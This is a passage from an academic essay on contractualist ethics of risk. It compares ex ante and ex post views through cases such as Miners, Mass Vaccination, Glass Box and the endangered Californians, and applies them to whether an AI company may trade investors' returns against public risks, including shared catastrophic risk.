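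Rüger disputes both parts of this criticism. The expected saving is two lives, but the chance that the safety work would save at least two workers is only about 60 per cent, and ex post contractualists can take that into account before they give up on Jones. He also denies that combining the futures is objectionable in the way that adding up headaches is, because a worker who dies in the mine loses her whole life, whereas no one suffers the sum of the headaches. In this respect the ex post contractualist's complaint belongs to a real person, even if we cannot yet name her.

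Rüger also observes that Jones wins because his claim is the strongest, and that his being identifiable adds nothing to it. So Frick's argument offers no general reason to prefer victims we can name, and it would not help a named person who faced only a minor loss.

Scanlon now agrees with Frick about the Miners case. In his essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's collection, he says Frick argues "convincingly", against Scanlon's 1998 book, that we should value better mine safety by how much it reduces each current miner's risk. Scanlon thinks that if the reduction is small and there are not very many miners, a trapped man can reasonably reject a principle that would let us spend the money on safety.

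### Frick's concession

Now suppose that 1,000 people will work in the mine, with the same reduction in risk for each. We should expect the safety work to save twenty lives. Each worker's claim is still worth 0.2 and Jones's 10, so the rule still requires us to rescue him. It would require this even with a million workers, when we should expect the safety work to save 20,000 lives.

Frick accepts that this "goes too far". He thinks that at some number of expected deaths, which he does not specify exactly, we ought to let Jones die. Since ex ante contractualism cannot support that verdict, he concludes that it must be supplemented with other moral principles. Frick thereby narrows the theory further than Scanlon had, because on his view contractualism does not cover even all of what people owe to one another. According to Suikkanen, being justifiable to each person then becomes one of the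 things that can make an act right, and no longer explains what rightness is.

John (2014) reaches a similar result in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, drawing on the work of the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. Rose drew attention to a conflict in prevention between saving the most people and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits common moral judgements in many cases of this conflict, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. He concludes that it identifies considerations any ethics of risk must include, even if it cannot provide a complete one.

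Rüger, less forgiving, argues that if Frick may appeal to general well-being whenever his theory gives an unwelcome answer, ex post contractualists may do so too. They could choose Vaccine 2 on the ground that a million paralysed legs are a far greater total loss than 1,000 deaths, 200 times as great on Rüger's figures. If its defenders can correct a theory at will, it predicts very little. The objection would be much weaker if Frick could say in advance when the other principles take over, but "some number of expected deaths" is too vague a threshold to apply.

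Scanlon tentatively suggests how contractualism could handle the larger mine. The value of twenty lives might make it unreasonable for Jones to insist on being rescued. The workers' own reasons for wanting a safer mine, though no stronger than before, might then be sufficient to reject a principle that requires the rescue. This resembles his revised treatment of the drowning swimmers, where other people's reasons can undercut an objection without making anyone's complaint stronger. He is not sure that the suggestion works, or even what we should do in the case.

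The content of the principle Frick adds also affects whether investors' losses count. Scanlon describes it as a response to the impersonal value of human lives. For an AI company, that principle would count a large number of expected deaths against release but give investors' lost returns no weight. Rüger describes it as a concern for people's well-being in general. That broader principle would count the deaths too, but it would also let the company add up the investors' losses, which is what contractualists had set out to prevent.

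### Why the Pareto argument cannot decide between investors and the public

Endörfer focuses on risky practices in which one group receives all the benefits and a separate group bears only the danger. Frick's single-child argument does not apply to such cases, because people do not all face the same gamble. Endörfer admits that real practices rarely divide people so neatly, but thinks that many still have net winners and net losers, and the losers are the people most obviously owed a justification.

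Applying this to an AI company is an inference from Frick's premises. In the earlier example, investors would each lose $1,000 if the company delayed a release. Suppose the release adds the same small risk of death for everyone, including the investors, and nobody gains from the product itself. If a life is valued at $10 million, an added one-in-10,000 risk of death is an expected loss of $1,000 per person, exactly what each investor would lose from delay.

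If the added risk is greater than that, even the investors do better when the company waits, so delay is best for everyone and the ex ante Pareto principle requires it. If the added risk is smaller, release improves an investor's prospects but worsens those of an exposed person who owns no shares. The choice is then competitive ex ante, and the principle does not settle it. This holds even if release worsens only one person's prospects, however many investors stand to gain.

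The company could avoid the conflict if its product improved every exposed person's prospects by more than the danger reduced them. Asking people to choose as though they did not know whether they owned shares would not work. In ex ante contractualism, as Suikkanen describes it, people discount a harm because nobody yet knows how things will turn out. They do know whether they are investors. If they had to choose without that knowledge, each would become Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who maximises average well-being, and the investors' combined gains could then justify the risk.

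The company therefore has to compare the strongest complaint on each side, as in Miners. The exposed person's position is closer to that of one of the 100 workers than to Jones's, since she wants a small reduction in her risk of death. The investor resembles Jones in that her loss is nearly certain and so keeps almost all its weight. But Jones has the stronger complaint in Miners because what he is certain to lose is his life, whereas an investor who waits for her returns will lose only money.

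## Judging risks by who ends up harmed, and the mixed views

On Frick's view, an exposed person has only a weak complaint against a release if her own chance of dying is small. Ex post contractualists instead ask how likely it is that anybody will die. If a death is almost certain, they give the eventual victim's complaint almost its full weight, even though nobody yet knows who that will be.

In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, Rüger (2020) reviews several attempts to turn this idea into a rule people can follow before they know the outcome. Ignoring probability would make a 10 per cent risk of being killed count the same as certain death. Waiting to see who dies doesn't help someone who has to decide now. Sophia Reibetanz proposed giving the victim's complaint its full strength whenever we know that someone will suffer the harm, and otherwise discounting each person's complaint by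 her own odds of suffering it.

Reibetanz's proposal makes too much depend on certainty. Suppose a villain puts one bullet in a six-chamber gun and pulls the trigger once at each of six people. One of them will die, so that person's complaint counts in full. But if the gun has a one-in-a-billion chance of misfiring, a death is no longer certain, and the strongest complaint falls to about a sixth of its strength.

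Michael Otsuka's solution is to scale the victim's complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm. Rüger imagines 1,000 people who each face a separate 0.1 per cent risk of death. The chance that at least one of them dies is 63 per cent, so the strongest complaint has 63 per cent of the weight of a complaint against death. Rüger thinks this still outweighs a complaint against the near-certain loss of a leg. An ex ante contractualist would give it only 0.1 per cent of the weight of a complaint against death.

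Rüger extends the rule to cases where people might suffer harms of different sizes. For each way things could turn out, we find the strongest complaint that any one person would have, multiply it by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

expected strongest complaint = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × strongest complaint in it)

We should then choose the option with the lowest figure. In Mass Vaccination, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 has a complaint of 8, as do the doomed children under Vaccine 3. A child paralysed by Vaccine 1 has a complaint of at most 2. With a million children, a death under Vaccine 2 is practically certain, so the rule selects Vaccine 1. With ten children, the chance of any death under Vaccine 2 is only 1 per cent, which reduces the complaint against it to 0.08, so the rule selects Vaccine 2. On these figures the verdict changes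 at 288 children, although each child's odds stay the same.

### The hostages in the glass boxes

Rüger's main example against Frick is Glass Box Villain. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must decide whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25. The heavy glass will deflect the bullets, but it will crack and permanently disfigure the people behind it, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you refuse to decide, he will kill everyone.

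In the first version, you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box. Her complaint against being shot is 10, and each of the others has a complaint of 0.5 against being disfigured. Nothing is uncertain, so ex ante and ex post contractualists agree that you should spare Zeta.

In the second version the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the ordinary one. Each hostage therefore has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, which gives each of them the following expected well-being:

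- If the villain shoots at the ordinary box: 1/26 × 0 + 25/26 × 10 = 9.62
- If he shoots at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that you should let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should matter so much.

The case also supports Rüger's suspicion that Frick has brought aggregation back in another form. An ex ante contractualist would spare the person in the ordinary box if there were 19 hostages behind heavy glass, but would let that person die if there were 21. Her choice changes at 20 because twenty losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10, and a utilitarian's choice would change at the same point.

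Frick would again answer that numbers matter only insofar as they affect each person's odds. If you could ask the hostages, all 26 would tell you to choose the ordinary box, including the person inside it, so sparing her would mean overruling everyone. Rüger concedes that his argument partly assumes its conclusion, since it relies on contractualists already finding the killing unacceptable.

Another possible reply is that somebody is already sitting in the ordinary box, so being shot at is not really in her interest. Rüger thinks Frick cannot say this, because Frick would vaccinate without the very expensive test, even though the facts about each child are already settled in that case too.

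Rüger imagines that we have tested all the children for the gene that makes Vaccine 3 fail, but a computer crash has wiped out the names of the 1,000 who have it. Every child's prospects are now the same as under Vaccine 2, so Frick must permit a vaccine he would forbid if we still had the list. There could also be two such vaccines, which fail different groups of 1,000 children. If we pick one at random and then recover its list of names but not the other's, Frick's rule requires us to switch, although switching only changes which 1,000 children are doomed.

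Frick's appeal to other moral principles doesn't help him in the hostage case either. General well-being also favours the killing, since 25 disfigurements add up to a loss of 12.5, while one death is a loss of 10.

In the thesis, Rüger adds an argument from foresight. A contractualist who learned the name of the person in the ordinary box would want to have spared her, whoever she was. You know this before you choose, so it seems irrational to choose the killing anyway. Frick told Rüger in conversation that a choice that was right given what people knew remains right afterwards, and that they have no reason to regret it. But Frick expects people to look ahead in some cases. He forbids a lottery that selects children for lethal medical experiments, even if it improves every child's prospects, because a doctor would later have to experiment on the children it selected.

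Rüger argues that anyone who looks ahead in the doctor's case should also do so in the hostage case. Frick could argue that one difference between the cases is important, because the doctor must later act against a child whose fate is known, whereas no one has a further choice once the villain has fired. Rejecting Frick's view also has a drawback, since ex post contractualists must sometimes go against what everyone affected would want. Rüger admits this is hard to accept, but finds it easier to accept than choosing what one knows one will want to undo.

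### Three ways to endanger California

Otsuka devised a sequence of cases to test how much it matters that a victim is unknown. Bastian Steuwer (2021) sets them out in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the government stops it. One method would cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The other would endanger forty million Californians, in a different way in each case:

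- **Dust:** A cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel:** A giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian purely by chance, and a falling ball will kill that person.
- **Guns:** A separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has a one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

As far as anyone can tell, each Californian faces the same tiny risk in all three cases. On the ten-point scale, that risk is an expected loss of 0.00000025, so Frick's rule requires saving Bob's leg every time. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both Dust and Wheel, because one person is otherwise sure to die in each.

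In Guns there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, but a 26 per cent chance that two or more people do. Otsuka thinks these possibilities balance, so only the expected number of deaths matters. Rüger objects that this allows aggregation, because the chance of a second death makes nobody's complaint stronger. His rule gives a complaint against death 63 per cent of its full weight, which is still enough to outweigh the complaint about the leg.

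Readers who agree with Otsuka about Wheel have a reason to accept the ex post view. Those who are persuaded only by Dust, where a particular person is bound to die from the start, may prefer Steuwer's view.

### Useful activities and the size of the group

Protecting unknown victims so strongly brings back the problem that Ashford and Fried raised about driving, flying and building. Rüger considers several replies. One is that some activities with trivial benefits may be wrong, but it is hard to believe this of all of them. Another is that a ban would deprive a driver of a lifetime of convenient journeys, not just one, but Rüger doubts that even this outweighs somebody else's death.

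The philosopher Sune Holm, whom Suikkanen cites alongside James, gives a better answer. Activities such as aviation also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, so banning them would harm people too. This argument works well for air ambulances and perhaps for aviation as a whole, but less well for pleasure flights, which a narrower principle could forbid. Likewise, an AI company could use it to defend a system that finds new medicines, but not one whose only benefit is profit.

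Suikkanen also lists Holm and Otsuka as defenders of the ex post view against Frick's argument from the single child. One way to resist that argument is to separate whether a decision was sensible from whether anyone can complain about the result. Clara may be sensible to take the risky vaccine, because the odds of harm are low, and still die from it. It takes a further argument to show that the low odds also weaken the complaint of a child who dies.

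Rüger suspects that the ban on aggregation is the underlying problem. He thinks each approach seems most plausible when its verdict matches the utilitarian one, as when Frick's supports Vaccine 2 and the ex post approach supports sacrificing one person's hand to protect several unknown people from death. Both approaches might therefore need at least some aggregation. His own hostage case doesn't fit this pattern, because he finds the utilitarian verdict there unacceptable.

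Steuwer raises a different problem for the ex post rule, which is that what it permits can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but it has a separate one-in-forty-million chance of killing each person. If the state treats everyone, the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent, and the rule may forbid it. If Santa Barbara County treats only its own residents, of whom there are about 450,000, the chance is about 1 per cent, and the rule may allow it. Every county could then treat its own residents, although the effect on each of them would be exactly the same as if the state had treated everyone. Steuwer asks whom the state would have wronged by treating everyone.

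Rüger answers a similar objection from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which someone must choose for a billion children one at a time. Rüger replies that this person should treat every child alike, and so has to consider the risk of the whole series. This answer is reasonable when one person makes all the choices, but less convincing for separate counties, each of which controls only its own water.

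### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer wants to protect the victim in Dust without forbidding ordinary risks, so he discounts complaints by objective probability. In Dust, a particular Californian already has the predisposition and is certain to die if the government releases the cloud. She is *doomed*, and her complaint keeps its full strength even though nobody knows who she is. In Wheel and Guns, no particular Californian is bound to die at the time the government decides. Whoever dies is *luckless*, and each person's complaint is discounted to one forty-millionth of its full strength. On this view, the government should sacrifice Bob's leg in Dust but save it in Wheel and Guns.

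Steuwer's main argument is that contractualism is about what we *could* justify to people, whether or not we actually speak to them. The theory already counts complaints that nobody will raise, so it would be odd to discount one just because we can't name the person who has it. A president who addressed "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" would be speaking to exactly one person, whereas in Wheel, a speech to "the Californian who will die" would not yet be addressed to anyone in particular.

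In a medical example, Deborah and Eric are unconscious and have different diseases, and their doctor does not know who has which. She must give both the same treatment, which will help one and harm the other. If she considers each patient's fifty-fifty odds, their interests seem to coincide. Steuwer thinks the doctor would be deceiving herself, because she knows that their interests conflict.

Another example comes from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an air base in the Second World War, only one pilot in four survived his missions. The commanders could have sent half the pilots on one-way flights with extra bombs and spared the rest, doubling each pilot's chance of survival, but they found this plan unacceptable. Steuwer thinks it would be just as bad if the pilots took off without knowing which planes lacked the fuel to return, because half of them would still be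 doomed. The example also gives some support to the opposing view, because a pilot who simply wanted to live would have good reason to prefer the plan that Steuwer condemns.

Steuwer argues that even if the laws of physics settle every event in advance, there can be objective chances between zero and one, because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Even someone who knew everything about people and coins, but nothing about their particles, could not predict the next toss. People can choose to toss a coin, but not to toss it with precisely the force that makes it land heads. At this level traffic and air accidents are matters of chance and their victims are not doomed in advance, so Steuwer can permit driving and flying.

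Awkwardly, whether a vaccine is permissible can then depend on its biological details. If it kills a few recipients through random mutations, they are luckless, whereas the same number killed through a genetic predisposition are doomed. Steuwer accepts this, but a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child would see no difference between the two.

The same distinction could apply to AI, though Steuwer does not discuss AI. Suppose a company releases a diagnostic system with a fixed error that will kill patients who have a rare condition. The company knows that some of its users have the condition but not which ones. On Steuwer's view, those patients are doomed, and the company may not discount their complaints. If the system instead made occasional random mistakes that killed the same number, the company could heavily discount patients' complaints. It is harder to say what follows when nobody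 knows whether the system contains a fixed error, because in Steuwer's examples of doomed victims, we know that some people are doomed.

### Counting both the harm and the danger

Rüger's 2025 survey, *Contractualism and Risk*, still presents ex ante and ex post as the two main opposing approaches. Suikkanen combines them by letting people complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they had to live under. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith, Smith can object to the danger even if the gun does not fire. If it fires, he can also object to being killed, and he may add the two objections together because both are his own.

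In Mass Vaccination, a child paralysed by Vaccine 1 can object both to her paralysis and to having faced a 100 per cent risk of it. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to her death and to the risk of it, but that risk was only 0.1 per cent. Suikkanen argues that if complaints about risk are strong enough, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint overall, and we should choose Vaccine 2. Under Vaccine 3, some children face certain death, so their complaints are stronger than those of the children who die under Vaccine 2.

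Suppose complaints about risk grow in proportion to the expected loss. On the ten-point scale, the paralysed child has a complaint of 2 about her leg and the dead child has a complaint of 8 about her life. For the paralysed child to have the stronger total complaint, a risk of harm with probability 1 must count slightly more than three times as much as the harm itself.

This is difficult to believe, and it fits badly with Suikkanen's concession elsewhere that shooting someone at point-blank range may be "ever so slightly" more wrong than killing them at Russian roulette, because the risk is greater. If risk counts three times as much as harm, the point-blank victim has a complaint of 40 and the roulette victim one of 15. Suikkanen could avoid this by measuring risk in another way, but would then have to explain which way and why.

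The proposal handles the hostage case better. On the same assumptions, the person in the ordinary box has the strongest complaint unless risk counts about 99 times as much as harm. So across a wide range of weights, Suikkanen's view both selects Vaccine 2 and spares the unknown hostage, which neither Frick's view nor Rüger's can do.

Suikkanen also claims that the view handles both of Frick's mine cases. The trapped miner can complain that people broke their assurance to help him, which settles the matter when few others are at risk. When a million miners are at risk, each future victim can add a complaint about a lifetime of serious danger. Suikkanen says that some version of the view will match whatever verdicts are right. This is a limited advantage, because if we must weight the complaints to fit the verdicts, the theory cannot help us when we are unsure of the verdict, as we are with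 a risky new technology.

### Different rules for different cases

Walen (2020), in *Risks and Weak Aggregation*, argues that we should normally judge risks ex post if we know that people's interests conflict, but ex ante if everyone's claims align or nearly align. Walen's reason for judging ex ante in such cases is that people who might later have had a conflicting claim have a duty to waive it for the sake of others. Patients, for example, waive a claim when they agree to an operation knowing the risks, so they cannot complain merely because it goes badly.

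Mass Vaccination with Vaccines 1 and 2 involves no conflict, so Walen can approve Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 creates a known conflict with the doomed children, so Vaccine 1 should be chosen under the ex post rule. In Walen's view, policy-makers need no new view of the risk when they confirm that people may make certain choices for themselves. But when they regulate a problem that emerges from many such choices, they are performing an act of their own and should judge it by whichever rule suits the case.

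Rüger objects that the line between the two kinds of case is too easy to move. Suppose we can either let a million people each face a 99.99 per cent chance of losing a leg, or let a different 10,000 people each face a 10 per cent chance of death. If everyone knows which group she belongs to, their interests conflict, and we should protect the smaller group. If nobody knows, each person faces either a 99 per cent chance of losing a leg or a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Everyone would prefer the small risk of death, so the conflict seems to vanish, although about 1,000 people will die if we choose that option, whether or not people know their group.

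Walen may have an answer. In a passage Rüger quotes, Walen counts a conflict as known if someone can identify the people with competing claims "either by name or by definite description". "The members of the smaller group" and "the person in the ordinary box" are such descriptions. But "the children for whom Vaccine 2 will fail" is one too, and if it counted, Mass Vaccination would no longer be free of conflict. Walen could exclude it by accepting only descriptions that already fit a particular person before we act. This is Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims, and it would make the two views similar.

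Rüger also thinks the idea of waiving claims supports a simpler reading, on which the ex post rule is correct but people's freedom to take their own risks sometimes overrides it. That seems right. So if an AI company's release would pay its investors at the expense of people who gain nothing, the two groups' interests are known to conflict, and the company would have to show why those people have a duty to waive their claims before it could discount the claims by each person's odds of being harmed.

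The table compares what each view recommends. The verdicts of the last three views on the hostages are inferences from their rules.

| View | Vaccine 1 or 2 | Vaccine 1 or 3 | Glass Box, known victim | Glass Box, unknown victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick: each person's own odds | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Spare Zeta | Let the one die |
| Rüger: the chance that someone is harmed | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 | Spare Zeta | Spare the one |
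| Steuwer: objective probability | Vaccine 2 if it fails at random, Vaccine 1 if the victims are doomed | Vaccine 1 | Spare Zeta | Spare the one |
| Suikkanen: harm plus risk | Vaccine 2 if risk counts heavily enough | Vaccine 1 | Spare Zeta | Spare the one, unless risk counts about 99 times as much as harm |
| Walen: ex post for known conflicts, otherwise ex ante | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Spare Zeta | Spare the one if "the person in the ordinary box" identifies someone |

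## Risks that would kill everyone or no one

Philosophers' cases about risk mostly involve *independent risk*, where one person's fate has no bearing on anyone else's, as with a vaccine that may fail any child, or a fixed number of victims, as with the one hostage behind ordinary glass. An AI system that might escape control and wipe out humanity instead poses a *shared risk*, where the harm strikes everyone or no one. Not all fatal risks from AI are shared, since a medical chatbot that occasionally gives fatal advice poses risks that are close to independent.

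Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. On average, the research saves fifty lives. But it lowers each person's risk of death by only one in two million, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, Arthur's money saves either 100 million people or none.

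### The same risk arranged in three ways

Suppose a company's release gives each of a million people a 0.1 per cent risk of death. The table shows three ways to arrange that risk. It uses the ten-point scale, and the last column follows Rüger's ex post rule, which multiplies a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim.

| Arrangement | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Each person's ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
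|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.01 | Almost 10 |
| Exactly 1,000 doomed people, whom nobody can identify | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| One shared gamble | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a million people each face an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of death, the chance that they all survive is 0.999^1,000,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. In the shared gamble, either everyone dies or no one does, so the probability that someone dies equals the probability that any particular person dies, and the two measures agree.

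The chance that someone dies is never lower than the chance that a particular person dies, since her death is one way for someone to die. So when everyone has the same thing at stake, an exposed person's complaint is never weaker ex post than ex ante. The ex post complaint is weakest when the risk would kill everyone or no one, because the two chances are then equal. Adding people to the group doesn't strengthen it in that case, whereas under independent risk it grows with the size of the group.

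In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer adds a fourth case that endangers California. In Gas, the government stops the comet's pathogen by releasing a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel and Guns. Steuwer compares the cases by ranking people in each possible outcome from worst-off to best-off and finding the chance that the person at each rank dies. In Wheel only the worst-off rank has any chance of death, and in Guns the chance falls steeply from one rank to the next. In Gas it is one in forty million at every rank. Ex post contractualists who would sacrifice Bob Johnson's leg in the other cases must therefore save it in Gas.

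When everyone shares a single risk, the ex post view gives the public much less protection from an AI company's release than it seemed to. If the release posed a million independent risks, the eventual victim would have a nearly full-strength complaint against death, which no investor's loss of money could match. If it posed one shared risk, the strongest complaint would be 0.01 of full strength. At $10 million per life, that is worth about $100,000, and a large enough financial loss could outweigh it.

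### Whether the leniency is a defect

Steuwer calls the result "bad news" for ex post contractualists. A death is just as bad for the person who dies whether she dies alone or with others, so ex post contractualists have reason to treat cases alike when the expected number of deaths is the same, but their own rule prevents this. They also often accuse ex ante contractualists of neglecting victims whom nobody can name, but their own view sometimes does so too, as in Gas.

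Ex post contractualists could restore equality by multiplying each Californian's complaint by the number who would die with her, but they would then need a reason not to multiply one football fan's disappointment by the size of the audience to justify leaving Jones in the transmitter room. One possible reason is that even a tiny risk of death is more serious in kind than a missed match. Steuwer replies that ex ante contractualists could make the same distinction and add up the tiny risks in Wheel, which would leave little reason to prefer the ex post view.

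Steuwer also doubts that tiny risks of death always matter. Suppose we can save only one of two people, and saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which slightly endangers other road users. If that danger always counted, we would be obliged to save the person who didn't need the ambulance, which he finds implausible.

The leniency looks worst in a case from Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can either remove the danger with an engineering project or pay for treatment that will save Donald, a dying patient in a faraway city. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, yet under both approaches the government should treat Donald, because each resident's complaint is only one two-thousandth as strong as his. Curran admits that this verdict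 is hard to accept, and lists unaligned AI among the dangers with the same all-or-nothing structure.

One way to avoid it is to judge a whole programme of protection. A government that protected 2,000 such cities from independent eruptions would have a 63 per cent chance of saving at least one of them, and with more cities the chance would approach certainty. Curran points out two weaknesses in this approach. First, a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint discounted by 30 per cent is still weaker than Donald's. Second, a government could add a useless project to a justified programme without making the whole programme unjustified.

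Another way is to look further ahead. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives. The chance that a particular building will do so is low only because severe earthquakes are rare, and it rises over a longer period. Curran thinks neither argument gives much support to efforts to prevent catastrophes in the far future, since nobody can be confident that those efforts will work. An AI company, by contrast, can be certain that holding back a system prevents whatever its release would have caused. But the longer view doesn't help here either, because if there is one chance in a thousand that a particular system is deadly, waiting longer does not make it near certain.

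The volcano is also a harsher test than the company's choice, because Donald will die if the government protects the city, while an investor who waits loses money. A complaint of 0.01 is far too weak to outweigh Donald's 10, but it may still outweigh an investor's complaint about lost returns.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, denies that contractualists should want equal treatment. Zameska distinguishes *definite standpoints*, which we know belong to actual people, from *indefinite standpoints*, which may belong to nobody. Definite standpoints take priority because only actual people can supply the reasons that contractualism weighs. When a release is certain to kill exactly 1,000 people, we know that someone occupies the standpoint of a person it will kill. In a gamble that will kill everyone or no one, probably nobody occupies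 that standpoint.

This is a good contractualist reason for distinguishing the last two rows of the table. The independent risks are harder to classify, because it isn't strictly certain that anyone will die. If a standpoint had to be certain to count as definite, a difference in probability hundreds of decimal places along would decide whether a victim got priority. Reibetanz had the same difficulty with the gun that might misfire. Near-certain standpoints could also count as definite, but that would require a threshold.

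### What we would decide if we knew everything

A further defence of the ex post view's concern for unknown victims also explains why shared risk should be treated differently. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) describe two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. She must give both the same medicine. One medicine would leave each child with a considerable visual impairment and a well-being of 0.8, where full sight is worth 1. The other would fully preserve one child's sight and leave the other child severely impaired, at 0.65, with each equally likely to be the one who keeps full sight.

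The riskier medicine gives each child an expected well-being of 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. If each child had a guardian who knew what would happen, one guardian would support the riskier medicine and the other would oppose it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa rightly gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off, so she would side with the losing child, whichever one that was. She already knows that she would choose the safer medicine if she had all the facts. According to their *Principle of Full Information*, she should choose it now.

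Someone might reply that an equal chance of full sight is itself valuable, because it makes the unequal result less unfair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether this is true. If it is, Teresa should count the fairness of the chance as part of each outcome. This might lead her to choose the riskier medicine, but she would still be deciding as she would with full information.

Like Rüger's argument from foresight, this reasoning protects the 1,000 doomed people in the table. But in the shared gamble, with full information, we would stop the release if it killed everyone and allow it if it were harmless, and we can't yet tell which we would do. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated or when a gamble affects only one person.

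Taken literally, the principle also gives no answer about independent risks, since there is a minute chance that nobody dies, and in that case we would have wanted the release. A decision-maker who averaged over the possibilities, instead of requiring the same answer in every one, could ignore such a small chance. But averaging would not produce a known loser in the shared gamble, where no exposed person would die so that another could do better. The prospect of such a death was much of the reason for giving unknown victims special protection.

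The leniency therefore seems defensible as an account of the objections each exposed person could raise on her own behalf. It remains troubling mainly because so many people would die at once, but whether that makes a shared risk worse is a separate question.

### Linked fates and the investors' different gamble

Ossenkopp, in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, argues that judging people's prospects one at a time can hide a conflict of interest. Suppose everyone in a town will lose a finger to a disease unless they receive a vaccine. In one case, the vaccine gives each inhabitant a small risk of death. In another, it kills the ten inhabitants who have gene X, but nobody knows who they are. Under Frick's approach, we should give the vaccine in both cases if the town is large enough. But if we knew who the ten were, we must not give the second vaccine, as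 with Rüger's lost list of names.

Ossenkopp thinks the argument for vaccinating is powerful in the first case but goes wrong in the second, where the interests of the ten conflict with everyone else's. Ossenkopp proposes a version of ex ante contractualism that takes account of how one person's outcome depends on another's. Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 carry the gene, so each resident has a 1 per cent chance of carrying it. If a test shows that Ann doesn't carry it, all ten carriers must be among the other 999, so her neighbours' risk rises slightly.

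That link is weak, and the conflict can exist without it. If each inhabitant independently had a 1 per cent chance of carrying the gene, Ann's result would give no information about her neighbours, but the vaccine would still kill about ten carriers. We would overlook these people if we recognised conflict only where outcomes depend on one another. Steuwer's description of them as doomed applies in both versions.

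If a catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, each exposed person survives only if all the others do, so protecting one person never endangers another. The danger itself therefore creates no conflict among them for ex ante contractualism to overlook.

When an AI catastrophe would kill the investors too, their prospects still conflict with those of the exposed public, although the two groups' real interests never do. In the gene X case, by contrast, everyone's prospects favour the same choice even though their real interests differ. If the AI system is harmless, releasing it enriches the investors and leaves everyone else no worse off. If it is deadly, delay is better for everyone. Knowing which is true would settle the dispute, but the company has to decide without knowing. The prospects conflict because an investor has a possible return to set against the danger, while an exposed person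 who owns no shares and gains nothing from the product does not.

This difference also means that ex ante and ex post contractualists can disagree about a shared risk even though they measure the exposed person's complaint in the same way. Suppose delay would cost each investor $1,000, release carries a one-in-15,000 risk of killing everyone, and a life is worth $10 million. Each person then faces an expected loss of about $667 from release.

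- Ex ante, an investor has to subtract her own danger from her return, so her complaint against delay is only about $333. The exposed person's complaint of $667 is stronger, and the company should wait.
- Ex post, the investor complains about the outcome in which the system is harmless and delay costs her $1,000. That outcome is almost certain, so her complaint keeps nearly all its weight. It outweighs the exposed person's $667, and the company may release.

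When a risk would kill either everyone or no one, the view that seemed more protective of the public is the more permissive one. The ex ante calculation is more convincing, because an investor who would die in the same catastrophe can hardly complain about losing the full $1,000 to caution without admitting that caution also protected her life.

James has also written about *systemic risk*, a term that describes how a danger arises. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) defines systemic risks as those that come from many people's interconnected actions, each innocent on its own and a negligible cause. Such risks are hard to predict, and their scale can make their effects grave. A catastrophe could be both systemic and shared, for example if several companies' AI systems interacted dangerously even though no single release would have been dangerous on its own.

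*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* summarises James's view as follows: fairness requires reasonably available precautions that give each person who bears the risk a favourable ratio of expected benefits. This standard depends on each person's own position, so it gives the same result for all three rows of the table. Like Morgan-Knapp's standard, it also addresses the conflict with investors, which remains even when everyone shares the same fate.

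## Investors' lost returns against one person's risk of death

In the examples so far, every investor is certain to lose $1,000. Real investors hold very different stakes, and delay may cost them only money they hoped to make. Frick's formula extends to investors, though he does not discuss them.

### What an investor loses by waiting

Suppose an investor bought a share for $100 that will be worth $140 if the company releases its new system and $90 if the company holds it back. Delay costs her $50 compared with release, but only $10 compared with what she paid. If she was not entitled to expect a profit from a dangerous release, delay may cost her nothing that she could claim.

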